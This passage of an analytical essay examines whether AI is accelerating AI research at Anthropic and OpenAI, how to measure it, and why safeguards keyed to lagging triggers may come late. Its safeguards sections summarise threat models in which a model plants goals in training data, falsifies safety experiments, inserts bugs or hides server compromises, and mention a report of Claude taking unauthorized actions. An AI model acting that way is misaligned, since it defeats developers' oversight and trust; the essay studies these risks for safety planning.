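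The most obvious weakness is that Claude rated Claude's contribution. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The task list also comes from July's records, so it could leave out work that people had stopped doing by then, which might distort the comparison with February.

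The rise from under 1% to 26% is also less dramatic than it looks. A task counts only once it reaches AL4, so a modest improvement can bring many tasks to that level at about the same time. And if Claude did 26% of the work instantly while the rest went at its old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI must also speed up much of the work it does not lead. It could do so by making the 26% ten times as fast and another 64% 1.7 times as fast, with the last 10% unchanged. These estimates treat a share of tasks as a share of time, which may be wrong, but they fit what Anthropic's staff told METR. According to thezvi, the staff said the acceleration comes mainly from AI assistance and not from fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

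thezvi also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near to full automating it by the end of that year. Such an extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Under Amdahl's law the last tasks matter most, so an error about them would greatly change the predicted pace.

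### What OpenAI measures

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked, so the ratio more than tripled in about two and a half months.

Running time measures effort rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to the ratio as one that spends eight hours on a successful experiment. OpenAI's count covers most but not all of its staff's use of coding agents. The company also defines "researcher" broadly, to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

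Use of coding agents has spread unevenly among OpenAI's researchers. At the start of the year, the median researcher by agent use used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 worth. Differences in the work probably explain some of the gap. But if some of it exists because most researchers have not yet learned to work as the heaviest users do, the models OpenAI already has could speed up its research further.

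Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI points out that its available computing power grew considerably over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

On September 6, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These systems need supervision. Among tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months and that would take a person four to eight hours, people stepped in at least once in over half. OpenAI used another AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the results may not apply to research whose success is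 hard to judge.

OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these figures. As agents take over the easier work, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would reduce that bottleneck if it could also judge which ideas to pursue.

### Developers outside the AI companies

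Outside studies give a better idea of how much extra activity turns into finished work, though few of the developers they cover do AI research. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) were at 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

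Amdahl's law could explain why releases sped up less than coding in the second study. If coding goes 2.8 times as fast and releases come out 1.3 times as fast, coding would have taken up about 36% of the original work, with design, testing and decisions making up the rest. But the 180% increase in coding is an upper figure, and developers might also have put more work into each release. An AI company whose engineers merge eight times as much code could similarly be producing better models only slightly faster.

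METR's trials instead compared the same people with and without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers who knew their projects well and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust the polls at Anthropic.

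That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have improved so much since early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) referred to newer data from a follow-up trial, in which developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many developers had also withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR therefore decided to change the design.

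The developers' reluctance is a sign of adoption. In about a year, AI had gone from slowing experienced developers down to being a tool many of them did not want to work without. Such reluctance also makes randomized trials, which give the best evidence of AI's effects, harder to run as adoption spreads.

### Why earlier technologies took decades

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had not yet done more for productivity and compared them with electric power. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by the end of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The share reached half about two decades later.

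Factory owners at first used an electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order the work was done and build lighter, single-story factories. Owners had little reason to tear down a working factory, so the change came only as old factories wore out.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes a related measurement problem. A company that adopts a major new technology spends money and staff time on new processes, training and software. Official statistics count those costs but miss much of what the company has built, so its measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, when the investment pays off. After adjusting for this kind of investment in connection with computer hardware and software, the paper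 estimates that American productivity was 15.9% above the official measure by the end of 2017.

The same thing could happen inside an AI developer. If engineers spend three months building tools for agents, the company may release fewer improvements during those months, even though it is preparing to go much faster. Its measured pace would then be lowest just before it accelerates.

### Whether the lag is disappearing

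An AI developer can adopt a new model much faster than a factory owner could adopt electricity. Staff who already work with agents can switch to a better model without learning a new tool, and thousands of agents can switch at once. The developer had to go through a long reorganization only once, to use the first useful agents.

Anthropic's recent models fit this account. The company finished training the last of its three new unreleased models in September or October, according to The Indian Express. By the time METR's work at Anthropic ended on October 29, users of the most capable internal model were reporting the 12x gains. If that model was the last of the three, they reported those gains within about two months of the end of its training. The polls are poor evidence of how large the gain was, but better evidence that people were already using the model for real work.

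Further changes in how researchers and models divide the work could still take time. A model that can lead a task saves little effort if researchers keep directing every step, which they have good reason to do until they have seen it succeed. The large gap between OpenAI's median and heaviest users also suggests that people within one company can adopt a model at different speeds.

Even if researchers adopted a better model instantly, they would still need time to build a better successor. As OpenAI describes it, researchers must design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior, and add it to a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest. Agents can shorten much of this work, but experiments still have to wait for chips, and training runs still take time, though more efficient methods could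 shorten them. Human decisions might also go faster if models develop better judgment or if people delegate more decisions to them.

Faster adoption makes a lagging trigger fire sooner, but it doesn't necessarily reduce how much progress a developer makes before its safeguards start. In the following cases, the pace rises from 1x to 3x and stays there, the trigger requires a 12-month average of 2x, and the developer again needs five months to decide and install the safeguards:

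| Time to climb to 3x | Trigger fires | Safeguards start | Extra baseline progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | month 12 | month 17 | 22 months |
| 6 months | month 9 | month 14 | 22 months |
| Overnight | month 6 | month 11 | 22 months |

The extra progress is the same in each case because the trigger always requires 12 months of it, and the five months at 3x then add ten more. But slower adoption leaves more time to prepare. A developer that began work on its safeguards on the day the model became available would have 17 months to finish them if adoption took a year, but only 11 if adoption were immediate.

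## What goes into the next model before the trigger fires

Once researchers use a model for their daily work, some of that work ends up in the model's successor, and this can happen before measurements show any speed-up.

### How one model's work enters the next

AI systems already help researchers write code, analyze papers and generate training data, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). These contributions enter at different stages of a new model's development. Before training, researchers run experiments to choose a design, and they write the code for it. During pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in artificial settings called training environments and learns from the grades it receives.

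| Contribution | When it enters | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic ideas | Before any stage of training | The developer can stop using an idea but cannot forget it |
| Experiments | Before any stage, when researchers choose a design | Repeating the experiments and any training that relied on them |
| Code | Every stage | Correcting the code and repeating the affected training |
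| Training data | Pretraining and later training | Removing the data and retraining from that stage |
| Training environments | Reinforcement learning | Repairing the environments and repeating that stage |
| Grading of outputs | Reinforcement learning | Grading again and repeating that stage |

Someone has to notice a fault before the developer can repair it, and repairs take more work the earlier the fault entered training. If an old model graded its successor's answers badly, the developer can go back to a copy saved before that stage. But if the old model wrote faulty pretraining data, the developer may have to repeat the largest phase of training.

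A model could also cause such faults deliberately. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model with goals of its own might plant dangerous knowledge or goals in the training data it writes, falsify safety experiments or insert bugs into code. It could also deliberately fail to report harmful behavior when a developer uses it to evaluate another model. These are possible threats, not observed incidents, but honest mistakes could enter by the same routes, as when a model that grades its successor carelessly reinforces bad habits.

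Algorithmic ideas are a model's hardest contribution to undo. A developer can restrict access to the model's weights, delete them or retrain them, but its researchers will still know any method the model helped them find. If a model discovers how to train equally good models with half the computing power, the developer can still use that method after deleting the model. Such gains are common. Forethought cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. In particular domains, some improvements made after pretraining helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold.

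Methods can also spread to other developers. METR's November assessment omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to ETV Bharat, that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that the information was also commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only reason to keep it secret.

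Mathur reported that Anthropic now assesses whether significant algorithmic advances are safe, and whether people can still monitor models that use them, before using those advances in training. This is a good time to reject an idea, because the developer has not yet committed a training run to it.

### When the next training run begins

The unreleased models that METR studied give some idea of how quickly one model follows another at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The completion dates were no more than two months apart on average. These are end dates, not start dates, and the models may have shared some pretraining.

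Anthropic can use a model for months before releasing it. When METR published its assessment on November 5, Model 2 had been finished for at least three months and was still unreleased. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the company, relays a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June. Anthropic employees were using a version of Mythos by March. Release dates are therefore a poor guide to when a model starts to affect its successor. Releases can also be less than seven weeks apart, as they were for Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

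Before customers could use Astra, OpenAI had planned the large training run that it put on hold in August 2026. This does not show when the run would have started or how much Astra had contributed to it.

A model withheld from release can still contribute to the next model. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its researchers could still use those models unless the company also restricted internal use. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also delayed some internal launches, which would reduce what those models could contribute.

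On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January because it had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation, according to Mathur. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The start of training is a practical point at which to require safeguards because a developer schedules its own training runs and knows when one is about to begin, whereas it has to detect a speed-up in research.

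Anthropic decided to delay pretraining before it disclosed that it had met its research threshold. Tech Trenches notes that the company's October 26 share offering documents already mentioned a recent decision to postpone pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a good reason to believe there was a delay, but it does not show whether the safeguards were ready when the delay ended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei proposes laws that would require outside testing and risk assessments. According to Mathur, companies would have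 to do the assessments before they begin training a new frontier model, and regulators could block training they considered too dangerous.

A check at the start of pretraining also comes after much of the research. Smaller-scale research continues during Anthropic's delay, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Such research can use most of a developer's computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

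If Anthropic's research continued at twice its old pace, a six-week delay would give it as much progress to put into the January run as it used to make in 12 weeks. The resulting model could be more capable than the one Anthropic would have started training in November. The delay would reduce risk only if the safeguards improved enough in those six weeks to offset any added capability.

### Four training runs before the safeguards

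In the earlier example of a gradual rise, the pace of research climbs from 1x to 3x over 12 months and the safeguards start in month 17. Suppose the developer begins a new training run every four months:

| Run begins | Pace of research | Baseline progress by then | Wait until safeguards start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 1.7x | 5.3 months | 13 months |
| Month 8 | 2.3x | 13.3 months | 9 months |
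| Month 12 | 3x | 24 months | 5 months |
| Month 16 | 3x | 36 months | 1 month |

Four runs begin before the safeguards start in month 17, three of them after the true pace passed 2x in month 6. The developer decides in month 14 that the trigger has fired but still begins another run in month 16. Delaying that run by one month would protect it. The run in month 12 would need a five-month delay, which a developer would be much less likely to accept.

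Some safeguards, such as checks on pretraining data, must be in place from the first day of a training run. In the example, the first run with these safeguards begins in month 20, when research has made as much progress as it would in 48 months at the baseline rate. The training schedule has added three months to the delay, during which research made nine months of baseline progress.

More frequent training produces more unprotected models but shortens the wait for a protected one. If the developer began a run every two months, eight runs would begin before the safeguards were in place, five of them after the pace passed 2x, and the first fully protected run would begin in month 18 instead of month 20.

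Forethought considers whether long training runs could keep AI research from speeding itself up, since a better method has its full effect only after the developer has trained a model with it. It replies that better methods can also shorten training. If a method halved the computing power a run needed, a four-month run could take two months on the same chips. But the developer might use the freed computing power to train a larger model instead, and the run would then take as long as before.

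### What safeguards lose when they are late

Delay can do the most harm in weight security, because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Clymer and colleagues warn that a thief could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without a large staff of human researchers. The delay does no harm if nobody steals the weights before security improves, so the risk depends on how well the developer protects them until then. Mathur reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number that Amodei considered representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The total does not show how many a thief could have used, but one serious weakness might be enough to steal the weights.

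Checks on AI-written training code lose nearly as much value when they start late. A developer can still read old code, but models trained with it may already have inherited its faults, and later runs may also reuse it. Clymer and colleagues add that an agent could compromise the developer's servers and hide what it had done, much as the Stuxnet malware hid its code from Iranian scientists. A late check might then run on machines that the agent had already altered.

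If a developer starts monitoring its internal agents late, it can still search any records it kept for past misconduct, but it can no longer interrupt those actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company paused some training environments to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which agents run. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. These changes can prevent similar actions in future, but they were made after the unauthorized actions had already happened.

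Outside oversight can't influence decisions that the developer has already made. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on July 15 appeared on November 5, after Anthropic had finished at least two newer ones. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, so the delay probably did little harm. But if METR had found a serious danger, the July models might already have helped build their successors.

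Alignment testing suffers least from a late trigger, because a developer can test a finished model at any time, perhaps with better tests than it had before. But if a model fails a test after months of use, the developer has to find and check everything it contributed. That would be much easier with records of which model wrote each piece of code, produced each set of data and graded each answer. A developer could start keeping these records long before it can justify more expensive safeguards.

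### Thresholds as deadlines

Clymer and colleagues propose finishing the safeguards before AI greatly speeds up research. Their paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. It sets two thresholds and recommends two safeguards for each.

A developer reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up AI agents in software research and development would cost the developer more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, the paper recommends that developers:

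- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and make sure they are safe, even as AI takes over more of this work
- have robust tools for detecting agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs.

Both measures should withstand deliberate attempts by agents to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

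The second threshold is the point at which AI agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. Such capabilities would be enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must also be able to get there with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. By then, developers should:

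- rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally
- have security that can keep AI systems, insiders and very well-resourced attackers from stealing critical AI software.

Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds are deadlines for completing the work, whereas a trigger starts an obligation. Treating a threshold as a trigger could delay safeguards by years because, by the paper's estimate, most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If the developer in the worked example began preparing only after its decision in month 14 and needed two years, the safeguards would start in month 38, after 102 months of baseline progress.

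Anthropic may already have passed the first threshold by March 2026. If its research staff were right that AI had increased their output about fourfold, giving up AI would reduce that output by three quarters, while laying off half the staff would reduce it by about half. Even a gain of slightly more than 2x would meet the definition. A developer that began a two-year preparation when the paper appeared in 2025 would not have finished by March 2026.

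The second threshold is harder to use as a deadline. Clymer and colleagues give no specific measure for it, because forecasting capabilities more than a year ahead may be difficult, and they acknowledge that AI may never reach it. For security measures that take years to build, a developer would have to act on an uncertain forecast. The first threshold is more practical because developers can track how much code agents write and how long a task they can complete. Clymer and colleagues also recommend strengthening safeguards gradually as automation increases, which would make it less important to predict either date correctly.

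### Whether a few months of feedback matter

Late safeguards would matter less if each model only slightly sped up work on the next, because several generations of increasingly capable models would then be less likely to arrive before the safeguards do. This argument does not apply to stolen weights or sabotaged training data, which can cause harm at any pace of research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, without more staff or chips. They follow a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, the models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

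return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. If efficiency and effort both tripled every year, the return would be 1. When the product of all three terms is above 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, so progress speeds up. When it is below 1, each further improvement is smaller than the last.

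To estimate the product, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They find that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, productivity doubles after about eight points, instead of the five it would take at 15%. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it appears to be strengthening.

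The paper acknowledges that this is a rough estimate. Engineers may overstate their gains, which would make 9% too high. But 9% is an average since coding agents appeared, so it could understate the current strength. The paper also came out in September, before METR's investigation at Anthropic ended, and it found no data on how much computing power developers spend on AI systems that do research.

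Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. Nine is 60% of 15, so in a simple version of the model each gain in capability leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. If staff and computing power kept growing as before and the strength of the feedback stayed at 0.6, capabilities would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help. That would exceed Anthropic's 2x threshold if its baseline were the pace without AI. Reaching the full 2.5x would take many rounds of feedback, but the first rounds add the most, so a substantial part of the speedup could arrive during a delay of even a few months.

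The feedback could also weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of training until another part limits progress. If the programs that run calculations on a developer's chips are already 50% efficient, for example, AI can at most double their efficiency. Models after such a spurt would arrive more slowly, giving the developer more time to prepare safeguards.

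## Measuring the speed-up and showing that AI caused it

The worked examples assumed that a developer knows its exact pace of progress each month. But a developer has to estimate that pace from a handful of models, and it can take about six months to distinguish a real doubling of the pace from noise. Anthropic and OpenAI must also judge how much of the speed-up AI caused, which takes even longer.

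### What to measure

Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in aggregate capabilities, so the natural measure is the slope of a combined benchmark score. A single benchmark would not do, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong models all score near 100%. Combining many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, covers a longer range. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a similar index of mathematics benchmarks. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a value a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model answers correctly is

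1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Epoch finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If a developer's best score used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28, its speed-up factor is 2x. This assumes that a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down, which nobody can check directly. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which it also calculates for models it has not released.

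METR instead estimates a time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Horizons grow exponentially, so doubling time measures their pace. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3x a year. For more recent models, the doubling time was about half that, at 3.5 months, or roughly 10x a year.

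Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If the computing power needed once halved every eight months and now halves every four, algorithms are improving twice as fast. A developer can measure efficiency early with small training runs, but can't be sure that a method will work as well in a large model until it has trained one. Efficiency covers only part of progress, since models also improve with more computing power.

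### Why the results come late

Researchers can't use a new model to measure the trend until it is finished and they have tested it, and outsiders usually have to wait for its release. thezvi writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain.

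Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the best model two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection and there were too few harder ones to show where its ability ended. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.5 months. That range is far too wide to judge whether progress in the last few months was unusual.

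METR can add harder tasks, but a new set of tasks can also change the estimates for old models. An index like Epoch's has the same problem, because it estimates model ability and question difficulty together. A revision can therefore make an apparent acceleration larger or smaller.

The faster growth in time horizons shows how long it can take to confirm a speed-up. In its original report, METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. This was speculative, since METR had only six data points, but models from 2025 later supported it.

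### How long a doubling takes to show

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a developer's scores normally rise by 14 points a year, and individual models typically land about 2 points above or below the trend. If σ is this scatter, t is each model's date and t̄ is the average date, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √Σ(t − t̄)².

The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in the estimated slope. With three evenly spaced models over three months, the dates are 0, 0.125 and 0.25 years. The sum under the root is then 0.03125, and the standard error is about 11 points a year. A doubling raises the slope by only 14 points a year, so the increase would be hard to tell from chance.

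| Models and period | Standard error (points a year) | A doubling, in standard errors | A rise to 1.5x, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 over 3 months | 11.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 over 6 months | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 over 9 months | 2.8 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 12 over 12 months | 1.8 | 7.6 | 3.8 |

If the true pace had not changed, chance would produce an apparent doubling about one time in nine after three months, but about one time in 600 after six months. A rise to 1.5x takes about nine months to become reasonably clear.

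Even with six models tested over three months, the error would still be about 9.6 points a year, because the dates are so close together. Reducing the scatter helps more than adding models. If better tests cut the scatter from 2 points to 1, the three-month error would fall by half, and a doubling would be about 2.5 standard errors. But some of the scatter comes from real differences between models, such as their size, and no test can remove that.

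The example also makes the developer's task easier by assuming that the developer knows the old pace exactly and knows when the change began. A developer that checks every month, or picks the starting date after looking at the data, will find more false accelerations.

This limits what a developer can gain from a short measurement window. In the earlier example of a gradual rise, the trigger fired a month and a half sooner with a three-month window than with a six-month one, but with this much scatter, the three-month figure would often be wrong.

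A steeper slope is also hard to distinguish from a one-time jump. Suppose one model scores 6 points above the old trend. A doubled pace would produce the same lead in about five months, so a score at that point would fit both explanations. Scores from later models are needed to tell them apart, because after a year a doubled pace would put the developer 14 points above the old trend, while a single jump would leave it at 6.

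### Estimating what would have happened without AI

To attribute a doubling in the pace of research to AI, a developer has to estimate what the pace would have been without AI. Nobody can observe that pace, so the estimate has to be indirect.

One way to show that AI caused an acceleration is to rule out other causes. Growth in a developer's computing power explains an acceleration only if that growth has sped up, because steady growth, however large, is already part of the old trend. Much the same is true of staff numbers, but a new idea is harder to rule out because it may not appear in any statistic.

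Another approach is to ask the people who use AI, but the developers in METR's trial did not notice that it had slowed them down. Outside experts also wrongly expected AI to speed up the work. According to the trial's summary, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, experts in economics predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

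A developer could also make some teams work without AI and compare them with the rest. This would provide the most direct evidence, but it would slow those teams down, and they would still benefit from ideas and code that others had produced with AI.

Even a good estimate of AI's share leaves room for argument about the speed-up factor. If the measured speed-up is S, and AI is responsible for a share a of the extra pace, the pace without AI would be

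S − a(S − 1).

METR measured a speed-up of 1.9x at Anthropic and, as Infobae reported, attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic's research would have run at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. At the same 80% share, the measured speed-up would have to reach about 2.7x before research was twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

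This matters for Anthropic's threshold because one of its two baselines is the pace without much help from AI. An 80% share would easily meet the separate condition that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

The choice of baseline, by contrast, could make the estimate too low. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff were already using Claude for much of their work. If AI had already made research 1.2 times as fast in that period, the pace without AI would be lower than the calculation assumes, and the AI-attributable speed-up would be about 1.9x instead of 1.6x. Whether Anthropic looks close to its threshold or well short of it therefore depends partly on how much AI helped two years ago, which is even harder to establish now.

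### Anthropic's evidence in 2026

Anthropic's February risk report relied on the staff survey that METR criticized in May. METR also found that the company had counted a missing answer as negative, and thought its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR asked Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence, some of which the company had. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had privately shared some results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

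By the time it assessed Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic was using the slope of the AECI. It fitted a straight line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, a lead of roughly five months. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above it, which Anthropic considered within normal error. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out when comparing the old and new slopes because it scored lower than Mythos Preview, which was already finished.

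Opus 4.7's ordinary score is weak evidence against a speed-up from Mythos, because a developer doesn't aim for a record with every model, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 may have come before Mythos was in wide use. Anthropic was right to measure the frontier, though this leaves fewer models for estimating the slope.

Todd considered several explanations for the Mythos jump. The jump was a single data point, and Anthropic had been behind on the index, so the company may have been catching up. It may also have used an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests the model was about five times as large. Such an increase brings future progress forward but does not make later progress faster. Alternatively, AI may have been learning general skills for working as an agent, in which case the acceleration should continue. Finally, AI may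 have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could progress three times as fast, but Todd did not think this was happening.

These doubts were sensible at the time, but later models made the first two less convincing. METR now dates the start of the acceleration to October 2025. Anthropic still treated Opus 4.6, released four months later in February 2026, as part of the old trend. The acceleration was probably under way before anyone could see it in the scores.

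The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below 2x. METR judged that this version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reported. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it had not yet found a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, although its estimate of "at least" 1.5x did not rule one out.

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that this is compatible with the determination Anthropic disclosed a day later, because the card is about one model and the determination is about where the company expects its research to go.

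A single model is hard to test against this threshold because the pace of progress is measured across a series of models. Anthropic relied on a forecast, which let it avoid waiting for more models. The first time a developer declared such a threshold met, it therefore did so without claiming to have observed the doubling.

### METR's investigation

The best outside evidence appeared on November 5, 2026, when several news stories, including ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. The claim came from METR, which had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 at the company's invitation.

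According to thezvi, Anthropic gave METR far more than benchmark scores. It provided records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, along with surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews. The staff records also showed who had been responsible for particular advances. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The benchmark trend gave a figure of 1.9x, but METR's overall judgment was less precise, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. METR also wrote, in a passage quoted by NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past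 year as in the two years before October 2025.

METR names AI as the main cause. It was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. The 80% is therefore an estimate for October 2026, not for the whole year.

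Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version of METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages in full, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR does not accept payment for its work, though the companies it evaluates have given it access to their models. METR's staff had not expected its conclusion. METR explained that a large acceleration would be surprising because each further advance tends to take more effort and progress has depended heavily on growing computing power. Most of the staff on the project came to accept the doubling, but some disagreement remained. The finding is more credible than it would be if the staff had predicted it, but outsiders still need to see the evidence.

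Anthropic largely agreed. McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." He said Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

The investigation took 11 weeks, with extensive help from the two Anthropic researchers who METR believes know the most about measuring this acceleration. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made about five months of baseline progress in that time. A developer that investigates continuously could reach a conclusion sooner, but it would have to start before it knew whether its research had accelerated.

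### Competing explanations

A breakthrough may already have caused a lasting acceleration, which weakens the argument that breakthroughs cannot explain one. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. Progress had clearly sped up on three of its four measures (its capabilities index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index). The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch also checked that more frequent releases were not making progress look faster than it was.

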